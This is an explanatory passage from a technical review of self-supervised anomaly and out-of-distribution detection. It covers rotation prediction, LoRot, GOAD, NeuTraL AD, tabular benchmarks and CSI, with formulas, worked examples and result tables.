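In the resizing task, the network predicts whether an image has been resized. Self-attention is a module inside the network rather than a task. It gives more weight to some regions and features than to others, and Hendrycks and colleagues added it to make distant parts of an image easier to compare. It raised the rotation-only detector's AUROC by 16.3 points, and adding the shift and resizing tasks together then raised it by only another 4.1. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that changing the architecture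 to a Wide RevNet, another type of image network, had a similar effect, raising the AUROC from 65.3% to 77.5%.

The detector that scored 85.7% used self-attention and the supervised detector, which scored 56.1%, did not, so the gap reflects both a better task and a better network. There is no way to know how much self-attention would have improved the supervised detector. A fairer comparison is with the rotation-and-shift detector without self-attention, which scored 77.9%, still almost 22 points higher than the supervised detector.

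The supervised detector did surprisingly badly, given that it trained on varied, real photographs as outliers. These came from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection from which Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the standard thousand classes. A similar detector reached 87.3% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet detector had only 1,300 normal images to learn from, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the gap. This baseline may not be the best that supervision can do.

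Some of the 30 classes, such as manhole covers, soccer balls, dumbbells and nails, also have no fixed upright position for the rotation task to use.

### A rotation head on a labelled classifier

For labelled multi-class detection, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the normal ten-class output for CIFAR-10 and added a four-way rotation head. Both read the same features from the last layer before the outputs. Write $L_{\text{rot}}(x)$ for the rotation loss of Gidaris and colleagues, averaged over the four rotated copies of image x. The network minimises the sum of two losses:

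$$-\log p(y\,|\,x)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{rot}}(x)$$

The weight λ, which sets how much the rotation task contributes to the training loss, was 0.5 in the paper's robustness experiments. The class output is trained only on upright images, so the network does not have to learn to classify an upside-down truck as a truck.

The detection score also has two parts. As printed, it is

$$\text{KL}\big[U\,\|\,p(y\,|\,x)\big]\;+\;\text{the rotation loss of }x$$

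Here U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, and the KL divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from it. The divergence is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and it grows as the classifier's predictions become more confident.

This formula adds two signals that work against each other. The KL term is usually high for familiar images, because classifiers are more confident on them, while the rotation loss is high for anomalies, because the network gets their rotations wrong.

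For example, suppose a classifier gives a familiar image 99% for one class and splits the rest evenly. The KL term is 3.82. If the rotation head gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every copy, the rotation loss is 0.11, and the printed sum is 3.93. For an unfamiliar image with 55% for one class, 5% for each of the others, and a probability of 0.3 for the right rotation, the two terms are 0.45 and 1.20, for a sum of 1.66. The familiar image therefore gets the higher anomaly score, which is the wrong order. Subtracting the KL term from the rotation loss corrects this, giving −3.72 for the familiar image and 0.75 for the unfamiliar one. The paper probably just omits the minus sign, since it would be hard to reach the reported AUROC with two terms that cancel each other.

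### Large gains on textures and digits, small ones on similar objects

Hendrycks and colleagues compared this system with the MSP of an ordinary classifier on eight OOD sets. FPR95 here is the false-alarm rate on familiar images, as in the outlier exposure paper. The figures are averages over five runs.

| OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with rotation | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
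| Gaussian noise | 8.1% | 1.2% | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| Two-valued (Rademacher) noise | 5.9% | 1.1% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 13.3% | 2.3% | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| Textures | 45.4% | 8.9% | 87.9% | 97.4% |
| SVHN | 25.7% | 2.7% | 91.9% | 98.9% |
| Places365 | 46.0% | 38.4% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| LSUN | 39.5% | 28.7% | 88.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 44.9% | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| Mean | 28.7% | 16.0% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

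The mean FPR95 fell by almost half, but textures and house numbers account for nearly 60% of the total reduction. False alarms fell from 25.7% to 2.7% on house numbers, but by only one percentage point on CIFAR-100, whose images are the most similar to the training data. Three of the eight sets are not photographs, and these were already fairly easy for MSP.

The rotation loss itself explains much of this pattern. Suppose an image looks the same at all four angles, as noise and many textures roughly do. The rotation head then gives every copy the same four probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_4$, and the loss is

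$$-\tfrac{1}{4}(\log q_1+\log q_2+\log q_3+\log q_4)\;\geq\;\log 4\approx 1.39$$

The loss reaches that minimum when all four probabilities are 25%, and favouring any one rotation raises it. An image with no orientation therefore always gets a high rotation loss, even if the network is poorly calibrated. House numbers have an upright position, but training on animals and vehicles does not require the head to recognise it.

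CIFAR-100 is different because its buses, pickup trucks, leopards and foxes stand the same way up as the trucks, cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. A network that can recognise an upside-down truck can probably recognise an upside-down bus. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 still rose by 3.7 points, so the ranking improved overall. But the method made almost no progress on the OOD images that the detector scores as least anomalous, and the FPR95 depends on these because the threshold has to be low enough to catch 95% of all OOD images.

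According to the paper's abstract, self-supervision "greatly benefits" detection of difficult, near-distribution outliers. The one-class experiments support this claim, but the experiments with labelled classifiers provide little support for it, at least if false alarms matter.

### Training and score changed together

The labelled experiment changed both the training and the score. The network trained with an extra loss, which may have improved its features, and the score included a rotation term that MSP does not have. Scoring the jointly trained network by its class probabilities alone would have separated the two effects, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not report that test.

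Their robustness experiments give some indirect evidence, because they measure only the class predictions. Joint training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9% on images with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. When some of the training labels were wrong, rotation training cut the average error from 27.4% to 21.8%. Adding the rotation loss to adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it, raised accuracy under attack from 44.8% to 50.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.7 points.

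So rotation prediction did change the features in a useful way. The network had to predict the rotation for this to work. When Hendrycks and colleagues only added rotated images to the training set with their normal class labels, accuracy on corrupted images dropped from 72.3% to 63.7%. None of these results measure OOD detection, though, and a network can get better at classifying corrupted images without getting better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes.

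A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues asked what was special about rotation and whether any auxiliary task would do. Another reviewer, after reading the authors' reply, still found it unclear why predicting rotations should help and wanted to see the same test with other self-supervised tasks.

### Holding out one class and keeping the score fixed

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, came closer to separating the two effects. They trained classifiers with and without a rotation head, then scored both with MSP and ODIN. Neither score uses the rotation head, so any improvement has to come from training with it.

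They also changed the test, because they thought the standard ones were measuring the wrong thing. A detector in real use should ignore a change of camera or of image compression and react to an unfamiliar object. Tests that take their OOD images from another dataset mix the two. To show how easy such tests can be, Ahmed and Courville fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, a model that contains no information about shapes. On four of five common OOD sets its average precision was between 96.8% and 99.8%. (Average precision is here the share of real anomalies among the images a detector flags, averaged over thresholds.)

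Ahmed and Courville propose leaving one class out instead. A classifier trains on labelled images from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the tenth supplies the anomalies, so all the images come from the same dataset. Random guessing gives an average precision of about 10%, and the pixel model reached only 11.2%. They also object to the one-versus-rest protocol, arguing that people who need a one-class detector are usually looking for subtle variations of the same object, not nine quite different ones.

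The rotation head raised the average precision of MSP from 34.9% to 40.2% and that of ODIN from 36.6% to 41.6%. These figures average three runs for each of the ten choices of missing class, and the spread between runs was well under one point. Joint training therefore improves detection on its own, but the gain is moderate and most anomalies remain difficult to detect. On STL-10, a similar ten-class dataset with larger images and fewer labels, MSP rose from 21.1% to 24.4%.

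The improvement also varied a lot between classes. MSP rose from 38.1% to 53.1% with cats as the missing class and from 40.9% to 52.4% with frogs, but only from 28.4% to 29.4% with ships. Cars were by far the hardest to detect, at 14.1% without the rotation head and 17.4% with it, probably because the classifier had been trained on trucks and assigned cars to that class.

Ahmed and Courville then tried finer distinctions, using five groups of ImageNet classes: 12 breeds of hound, ten kinds of car, nine snakes, six spiders and six fungi. They again left out one class from the group at a time.

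| Group | Guessing | MSP, no auxiliary task | MSP, with rotation head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| Cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| Snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| Spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| Fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% |

The gains here are between 0.1 and 1.7 points, and several are no larger than the variation between runs. With ODIN, the results for hounds and cars were slightly lower with the rotation head than without it. One would expect this if the task mainly teaches a network the usual orientation of objects, since a beagle and a basset hound have the same usual orientation.

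On the same groups, Ahmed and Courville also tried replacing rotation with contrastive predictive coding, in which the network predicts the features of one patch of an image from the patches above it and picks the true patch out of a set of decoys. They had to use a smaller network, so the scores before adding the task were lower. MSP rose by 2.9 points on fungi and 2.4 on cars, and by 0.6 or less on the other three groups. Rotation is evidently not the only task that helps, and on cars it may not be the best one.

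Joint training also made the classifiers more accurate. On CIFAR-10 with one class missing, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.8%, so any method that improves a classifier might improve detection too. Ahmed and Courville tested this by masking a square near the centre of each training image, a common way to improve accuracy. Accuracy rose to 96.3%, while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. The half-point drop is within the variation between runs, so although they describe it as a decline in detection, it is better evidence that a small gain in accuracy does not necessarily improve detection. Masking raised accuracy by much less than the rotation head did, so the comparison is not very close.

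### Rotating only part of the image

The joint training described so far takes a lot of computation because each training image has to pass through the network once for the class task and four more times for the rotations. In *Tailoring Self-Supervision for Supervised Learning*, Moon, Kim and Heo (2022) looked for a way to reduce this computation by having both tasks share one copy of the image.

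Using the same copy of an image for classification and rotation prediction does not work well if the whole image is rotated. The classifier then has to name rotated objects, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.4%. Moon and colleagues attribute this to the difference between rotated and ordinary images. A classifier trained on upright images kept only 58% of its accuracy on rotated ones.

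Their solution, called LoRot (for localizable rotation), rotates a small part of the image and leaves the rest alone. It comes in two versions:

- **LoRot-I** picks a random square, at most half as wide as the image, and rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network predicts the angle, so there are four answers.
- **LoRot-E** divides the image into quarters and rotates one of them. The network predicts both the quarter and the angle, which gives 16 answers.

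Both alterations leave most of the picture intact, and the same classifier kept more than 90% of its accuracy on images altered in either way. Training passes the same number of images through the network as training an ordinary classifier. At test time, Moon and colleagues rotate nothing and score an image only by how far its class probabilities are from uniform. They measured this to take half as long as the method of Hendrycks and colleagues.

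They re-ran the whole-image method with a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five runs. The "fixed" datasets are harder versions of LSUN and ImageNet, without the traces that careless resizing had left in the originals.

| OOD images | Ordinary classifier | Whole-image rotation | LoRot-I | LoRot-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.6% | 96.1% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
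| LSUN, resized | 90.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet, resized | 87.8% | 96.9% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| LSUN, fixed | 84.3% | 91.0% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| ImageNet, fixed | 85.3% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 89.1% | 90.1% | 90.6% |

LoRot beat whole-image rotation on five of the six sets without any rotation term in its score. Together with Ahmed and Courville's results, this is good evidence that the training alone improves detection. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC rose by as much as 7.1 points, but the ordinary classifier was weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues' (83.5% against 87.2%), which left more room for improvement.

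House numbers are the exception. Moon and colleagues suggest that these images contain so much plain background that rotating a small patch often changes nothing. The difference in scoring may matter just as much, because a rotation term should help most on house numbers and LoRot's score doesn't have one. Scoring the whole-image network with and without its rotation term would be an easy way to test this.

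Moon and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of features a network must learn for LoRot. An ordinary classifier can rely on whatever separates its classes most easily, such as a cat's face. To detect whether a random patch has been rotated, a network must also learn features of legs, tails and wheels, which makes it less likely to classify an unfamiliar animal with a cat-like face as a cat.

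One of their own experiments fits this explanation badly. They varied the patch size down to 2×2 pixels, which is far too small to contain a leg or a wheel. With these tiny patches, the AUROC averaged over the six OOD sets was still 93.6%, compared with 94.6% for the standard LoRot-I, 93.7% for whole-image rotation and 86.1% for the ordinary classifier. They therefore kept nearly nine-tenths of LoRot-I's gain over the ordinary classifier. Moon and colleagues suspect that small patches act more like data augmentation, slight alterations that make a network less dependent on exact pixel values. Larger patches helped somewhat more. Squares of exactly half the image's width reached 95.1%, but classification accuracy fell to 94.5%, below that of the ordinary classifier.

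The benefit also depends on what the classifier has already learned. Moon and colleagues added both kinds of rotation to supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of all images with the same label. With a larger network, a ResNet-50, supervised contrastive learning alone averaged 97.0% on the six OOD sets. Adding whole-image rotation on separate copies of the images left the average almost unchanged at 96.9%, while LoRot-I raised it to just under 98%.

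## Transformation prediction on tables and other data that are not images

Rotation prediction relies on images having a right way up. A row of a medical table, such as a patient's age, pulse and temperature, has no orientation, so tables need other transformations. In 2020, Bergman and Hoshen chose these transformations at random, and a year later another group trained small networks to produce them. Both groups reported better detection than earlier methods, but later comparisons on many more tables found little or no advantage over measuring distances between the raw rows.

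### GOAD: random maps and a centre for each

Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, treat a row as a list x of numbers. Their detector, GOAD, replaces the rotations with M affine maps:

$$T(x,m)=W_m x+b_m$$

The entries of the matrix $W_m$ are random, so each output number is a randomly weighted sum of the row's values. The flips, shifts and rotations of Golan and El-Yaniv are special cases of affine maps, because they only move or copy pixels. For tables, Bergman and Hoshen set $b_m$ to zero and mostly used 256 maps. A network can learn to recognise which map produced an output because normal rows fill only part of the space of possible rows, and each map moves that part to a different place.

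Bergman and Hoshen also changed the score. Golan and El-Yaniv's simple score is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct transformation, but the classifier has learned only from normal data. A transformed anomaly belongs to none of the M groups, so ideally all M probabilities would be zero. The softmax forces them to sum to one, and the way it divides this total among the groups is arbitrary, so the scores of anomalies have a very high variance. Outlier exposure would help, but tables differ too much from one another for a general collection of outliers to exist.

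GOAD instead gives each transformation a centre. A network f maps every transformed row to a point in feature space, and the centre $c_m$ is the average point for transformation m over the training set. The probability of transformation m′ depends on the distance to its centre:

$$P(m'\,|\,T(x,m))=\frac{e^{-\lVert f(T(x,m))-c_{m'}\rVert^2}}{\sum_{\tilde m}e^{-\lVert f(T(x,m))-c_{\tilde m}\rVert^2}}$$

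The training loss for copy m of row $x_i$ is

$$\max\Big(\lVert f(T(x_i,m))-c_m\rVert^2+s-\min_{m'\neq m}\lVert f(T(x_i,m))-c_{m'}\rVert^2,\;0\Big)$$

The loss is zero when the squared distance to the correct centre is smaller than the squared distance to the nearest wrong centre by at least the margin s. Bergman and Hoshen add an ordinary classification loss to stabilise training.

Distances alone do not cure the overconfidence. Suppose there are two transformations, and a normal copy has squared distances of 0.5 to the correct centre and 4 to the wrong one. The correct transformation gets a probability of 97.1%. An anomaly far from both centres, with squared distances of 100 and 104, gets 98.2% and so looks more normal. GOAD therefore adds a small constant ε to every exponential, giving a corrected probability $\tilde P$. With ε at one millionth, the normal copy still gets 97.1%, but the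 anomaly gets 50%. The anomaly score adds up the results over all the copies:

$$\text{Score}(x)=-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \tilde P(m\,|\,T(x,m))$$

Without the constant ε, the formula for P is an ordinary softmax classifier with a linear output layer. Expanding the squared distance gives $\lVert f\rVert^2-2c_{m'}\!\cdot f+\lVert c_{m'}\rVert^2$, and the first term cancels because it is the same for every centre. GOAD therefore differs from such a classifier only in ε and the training loss. This may be why *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021), which reimplemented GOAD with an ordinary classifier, found similar performance and called the distance-based formulation "not necessary".

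### GOAD's results on images and tables

On images, Bergman and Hoshen kept the 72 geometric transformations. Random affine maps did worse because they scramble the arrangement of pixels, which convolutional networks rely on. GOAD's mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 88.2%, compared with 86.0% for Golan and El-Yaniv's Dirichlet score and 81.6% for their simple average. On Fashion-MNIST, the three figures were 94.1%, 93.5% and 79.8%. The bags class alone accounts for GOAD's lead over the Dirichlet score there.

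The 79.8% result supports the objection to plain classification scores. With sandals as the normal class, the simple average had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. The Dirichlet score reduced that to about one point with the same kind of classifier, so distances to centres are not the only remedy.

The tabular tests used four datasets. Arrhythmia (274 columns) and Thyroid (6 columns) are small medical tables. KDD contains records from a simulated military computer network. About 80% of them are attacks, so attacks count as normal and ordinary traffic as the anomaly. KDDRev does the reverse. The measure is the F1 score, with the threshold set to flag as many rows as there are anomalies, so F1 equals the share of flagged rows that are real anomalies.

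| Dataset | One-class SVM | Local outlier factor | Autoencoder ensemble | GOAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 45.8% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Thyroid | 38.9% | 52.7% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| KDD | 79.5% | 83.8% | 92.7% | 98.4% |
| KDDRev | 83.2% | 81.6% | 95.9% | 98.9% |

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of training data around a point with the density around its neighbours. GOAD clearly improved results on the network data but only matched the autoencoder ensemble on the medical tables. On those tables, it worked best with a linear classifier and a single pass over the training data. Bergman and Hoshen acknowledge that deep learning brought no benefit on the small datasets. On KDD, an ordinary softmax did slightly better than the centres.

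Such settings would be hard to find without labelled anomalies. *Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (2023) compares three configurations of GOAD, named after the datasets Thyroid, KDDRev and KDD, on a larger set of tables. On Thyroid, their F1 scores were 72.5%, 17.2% and 32.9%, respectively. On Optdigits, a table of handwritten digits, the ranking reversed, with scores of 0.3%, 45.8% and 36.5%.

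### NeuTraL AD: learning the transformations

*Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021) introduces NeuTraL AD, which trains the transformations along with the rest of the system. K small networks each turn an input x into an altered copy $x_k$. In one version, each network produces a mask of values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the input by it. After training on recordings of spoken digits, several masks blanked out whole frequency bands, and another emphasised the middle frequencies in the first half of the recording. An encoder f then turns the original and its copies into features.

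Trainable transformations create new shortcuts. If the task is to predict the transformation, each small network can overwrite the input with a fixed pattern that identifies it. The prediction is then perfect for any input, normal or not. If the loss is SimCLR's, the small networks can leave the input unchanged, because two identical copies are easy to match. Qiu and colleagues prove that both losses reward these trivial solutions. They want each copy to retain information about the original and also to differ from the other copies, and their loss for one input combines the two requirements:

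$$S(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{h(x,x_k)}{h(x,x_k)+\sum_{j\neq k}h(x_j,x_k)},\qquad h(a,b)=\exp\!\big(\text{sim}(f(a),f(b))/\tau\big)$$

As in SimCLR, sim is the cosine similarity and τ the temperature. The loss is low when each copy resembles the original more than it resembles the other copies. With two unchanged copies, all similarities are 1, each fraction is 1/2 and the loss is 1.39. If each copy has a similarity of 0.8 to the original and 0.3 to the other copy, with τ at 0.5, the loss is 0.63. The same formula gives the anomaly score at test time, without comparing the example to any others.

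Qiu and colleagues prove that neither trivial solution minimises this loss, but they do not rule out other trivial solutions. The loss depends only on how the K + 1 sets of features are arranged relative to one another, so a flexible enough network could in principle produce the same ideal arrangement for every input and give all inputs the same score. The networks in the experiments have no bias terms, which makes such a solution harder to reach. Ruff and colleagues also used this restriction against collapse in Deep SVDD.

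For time series, the task was to decide whether a whole recording was anomalous, not to find anomalous moments within it. The table gives AUROCs for the usual one-versus-rest test and, in the last two columns, for a harder test in which all classes but one are normal.

| Dataset | LOF | GOAD | Hand-made transformations | NeuTraL AD | LOF, harder test | NeuTraL AD, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
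| Spoken Arabic digits | 98.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 93.1% | 85.1% |
| Naval hand signals | 89.2% | 87.1% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 71.2% | 74.8% |
| Pen movements | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 99.3% | 90.3% | 87.4% |
| Simulated seizures and other activities | 56.1% | 76.7% | 80.4% | 92.6% | 54.7% | 80.5% |
| Racket sports | 57.4% | 79.9% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 59.4% | 80.0% |

Learned transformations beat GOAD's random ones on all five datasets and beat Qiu and colleagues' hand-designed ones on four. The largest gain was on the seizure data, which contain only 275 recordings of healthy volunteers. In the paper's introduction, Qiu and colleagues describe this gain as a rise from 82.6% to 92.6%, but DROCC, another detector in the same comparison, reached 85.8%. They also used a tenth of the test set to choose how the small networks alter the input, which a real user could not do. When the normal data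 became more varied, LOF, a method from 2000, did better than the learned transformations on the spoken digits and the pen movements.

On the four tables, NeuTraL AD reached F1 scores of 60.3% on Arrhythmia, 76.8% on Thyroid, 99.3% on KDD and 99.1% on KDDRev. It beat GOAD on all four with only 11 transformations, though three of the gains were under 2.5 points. The largest gain was on Arrhythmia, but isolation forest, which scores a row by how few random cuts separate it from the others, had already reached 57.4% there.

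### Features against raw columns

Four tables are too few to show that auxiliary tasks help on tables in general. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, tested such tasks on 26 tables. They trained a ResNet and a transformer designed for tables on several tasks, including rotation in the mathematical sense, predicting which cells were masked, and contrastive learning. They then ran simple detectors on the networks' features and compared the results with those on the raw columns. On the raw columns, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which scores a row by its distance to the closest training rows, did at least as well as every auxiliary task.

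Mai and colleagues' explanation is that the networks add directions to the feature space that have nothing to do with the anomalies. A distance adds up differences in every direction, so differences in the irrelevant directions can hide the ones that reveal an anomaly. For example, suppose an anomaly differs from normal rows by 5 units in one column, which adds 25 to the squared distance. A hundred columns of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 add about 200 to the squared distance between any two rows. That amount varies by about 28 from pair to pair, which makes the 25 hard to detect.

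They supported this explanation by keeping only the residual subspace of the features, the directions left after removing those in which the training data vary most. This recovered the lost performance. So the networks had kept the information needed to find the anomalies, but a detector that used all their features could not easily use it. Images are different because a single pixel carries very little information, while people usually choose a table's columns because they are informative.

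There were exceptions for particular kinds of anomaly. Contrastive tasks did best on anomalies that lie just outside nearby normal data or form their own cluster. Rotation and mask prediction did best on rows whose values are each ordinary but break the usual relation between columns. This makes sense for mask prediction, because a network can detect a replaced value only by comparing it with the values in the other columns.

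Defenders of auxiliary tasks have two good replies. Many of the 26 tables are small, and GOAD's own results suggest that deep networks need a lot of data. Mai and colleagues also tested features rather than complete systems, so they did not run GOAD or its contrastive rival ICL with their own anomaly scores. (ICL splits a row into two parts and trains a network to match parts of the same row.)

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, had already tested both complete systems on tables from ODDS, the collection that Mai and colleagues later used. GOAD's own score averaged an AUROC of 78.2%, while k-NN on GOAD's features averaged 87.6%. The corresponding figures for ICL were 88.9% and 89.4%, and k-NN on the raw columns reached 90.2%. The second reply therefore does not help GOAD, because its own score was the weakest part of the system. Hoshen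 co-wrote both this paper and the GOAD paper.

### Comparisons on hundreds of tables

Two benchmarks from 2026 confirm GOAD's weakness on a larger scale, though the contrastive methods do better in them. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran complete systems on 47 tables. For each method, they used the single group of settings that gave the highest average AUROC across all the tables. Even with this advantage, GOAD averaged only 60.9%. NeuTraL AD averaged 80.8% and ICL 82.1%, about the same as LOF at 81.7%. A normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable each row is, averaged 85.8%.

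GOAD did far better on features that a pretrained network had computed from images, scoring 93.3% on CIFAR-10, close to NeuTraL AD's 94.1%. It seems to struggle with ordinary tables, not with all lists of numbers.

In *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same 47 tables to test how much training contributes. Their detector passes each row through one untrained layer of random weights. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average normal row, adjusted for how much the features vary and correlate. The detector averaged 86.4%, level with the best trained detectors in their comparison, whereas the Mahalanobis distance on the raw columns gave 82.4%. Random maps can therefore be useful without a prediction task. Yi and colleagues did not test GOAD, but it would now have to beat this baseline to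 show that its training helps.

*TaskBridge* (Choi, Lee and Yoo, 2026) reports the largest comparison, of 31 methods on 790 real tables. GOAD was again near the bottom, with an average AUROC of about 60%, while ICL reached 71.8% and k-NN 76.3%. But the best result, 80.2%, came from a new kind of auxiliary task.

TaskBridge creates labels for the normal rows, such as which cluster a row belongs to or whether one of its columns is high or low. It gives these labelled rows as examples to a model pretrained on many artificial tables, and the model predicts the label of a new row without further training. The rule that produced the labels also assigns one to the new row, and the row counts as anomalous if the model gives that label a low probability. Golan and El-Yaniv's score uses the same logic with a different prediction task. To choose labelling rules for each table, TaskBridge tests them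 on held-out normal rows and on damaged copies of those rows. One way to damage the copies is to shuffle values between rows, which breaks the relations between columns.

The pretrained model alone does not explain the result. TabPFN, another model of this type, averaged 73.6%, below k-NN, when it estimated the probability of each row column by column. Detection also got worse when Choi and colleagues chose the tasks at random.

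## CSI: contrasting an image with rotated copies of itself

Photographs have a usual orientation, and *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) made better use of it by combining rotation prediction with contrastive learning. The name stands for "contrasting shifted instances".

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR normally don't rotate images, because training a network to match rotated copies makes it discard information about orientation. In *Rethinking Rotation in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by training a simple classifier to name CIFAR-100 objects from the learned features. Adding rotated copies as matches for the original image lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 61.1% with SimCLR and from 62.7% to 57.2% with MoCo v2, another contrastive method.

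In CSI, Tack and colleagues instead treat a rotated copy as a different image, and training pushes its features away from those of the original. They call a transformation used this way a shifting transformation because it moves an image out of the training distribution. An image of an upside-down horse, for example, serves as a pseudo-anomaly, which is a normal image altered to stand in for an anomaly.

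### The loss

CSI starts from a batch of B photographs and rotates each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which gives 4B images. It then runs SimCLR on all of them. Write $\mathcal{B}_S$ for the batch under rotation S:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con-SI}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCLR}}\big(\mathcal{B}_{0}\cup\mathcal{B}_{90}\cup\mathcal{B}_{180}\cup\mathcal{B}_{270}\big)$$

SimCLR makes two altered copies of every image, 8B in total. Each copy has one partner, made from the same photograph at the same angle. The other 8B − 2 copies are negatives, and six of them show the same photograph at other angles.

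Suppose the batch is a single photograph, so each copy is compared only with its partner and the six copies at other rotations. A network that ignores rotation might give all seven a similarity of 0.9. The probability of picking the partner is then 1/7, and the loss is 1.95. At the paper's temperature of 0.5, lowering the similarity of the six rotated copies to 0.1 raises the probability to 45% and reduces the loss to 0.79. For a photograph of a plain ball, which looks nearly the same at every rotation, no network could do much better than 1/7.

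The second part of the loss is a rotation classifier like the one used by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is a single linear layer on top of the encoder's features f, whereas the contrastive loss uses features z that a small extra network computes from f. The joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSI}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{con-SI}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls-SI}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls-SI}}$ is the ordinary classification loss for the four rotations, averaged over all the copies. Tack and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout.

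The two parts overlap but are not redundant. The contrastive loss only requires an upside-down horse to differ from the same horse upright, while the classifier also requires all upside-down horses to have something in common.

### Scoring a test image

Tack and colleagues found two useful signals in contrastive features. One is the cosine similarity between the test image and the most similar training image $x_m$. The other is the length, or norm, of the test image's own feature vector. They multiply the two:

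$$s_{\text{con}}(x)=\max_m\ \text{sim}\big(z(x_m),z(x)\big)\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

The full score adds this up over the four rotations, comparing each rotated test image with training images rotated in the same way, and includes the classifier's logit for the correct rotation:

$$s_{\text{CSI}}(x)=\sum_{S}\left[\frac{s_{\text{con}}(S(x))}{a_S}+\frac{\text{logit}_S(S(x))}{b_S}\right]$$

Here $a_S$ is the average norm of the training images under rotation S, and $b_S$ is their average logit for that rotation. Dividing by these averages puts the eight terms on a common scale. Each term averages 1 over the training images, so a training image scores 8 on average. Anomalies should score lower.

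For example, take a detector trained on horses, with an average norm of 20 and an average logit of 10 at every angle. A photograph of a frog might give these (invented) values:

| Rotation | Similarity to nearest horse | Norm | Logit for the correct rotation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.80 | 12 | 6 | 0.48 + 0.60 = 1.08 |
| 90° | 0.70 | 10 | 3 | 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 |
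| 180° | 0.75 | 12 | 4 | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |
| 270° | 0.70 | 10 | 2 | 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 |

The frog scores 3.13. A new photograph of a horse with a similarity of 0.95, a norm of 19 and a logit of 9 at every angle would score 7.21. In their main experiments, Tack and colleagues also average the score over random crops and colour changes of the test image.

Surprisingly, the norm helps even though the training loss depends only on cosine similarity, which ignores length. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way to make two copies more similar. For example, the vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the part they share grows from 1 to 5 and the difference between them stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.98. Training does this only for normal images, so their vectors should end up longer. Consistent with this, the norm separated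 CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better as training went on.

Measurements in *CSI* (2020) support using the norm, though the paper's argument for it is informal and one of the NeurIPS reviews complained that it gave little motivation. On one-class CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 90.1% with similarity alone, 92.7% with the norm alone and 93.3% with both. The gap between the norm and similarity was larger on ImageNet-30, the 30-class set that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled, where the norm scored 88.6% and similarity 83.2%.

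### One-class results and a stronger baseline

Tack and colleagues trained every CSI model from scratch with a ResNet-18. They also re-ran three earlier detectors on the same network, which makes the comparison much fairer than comparing published figures. The table gives mean AUROCs for the one-versus-rest protocol.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 superclasses, ResNet-18 |
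|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 83.3% | 88.4% | 77.7% |
| Rotation and shifts | 90.1% | 89.8% | 79.8% |
| GOAD | 88.2% | 85.1% | 74.5% |
| CSI | – | 94.3% | 89.6% |

Plain rotation prediction gained five points just from a different network and training settings. Hendrycks and colleagues gained 6.8 points by predicting shifts as well as rotations, but on the ResNet-18 the shifts add only 1.4. For frogs, the gain shrinks from 9.3 points to one. GOAD instead lost three points, so small differences between published figures in this literature mean very little.

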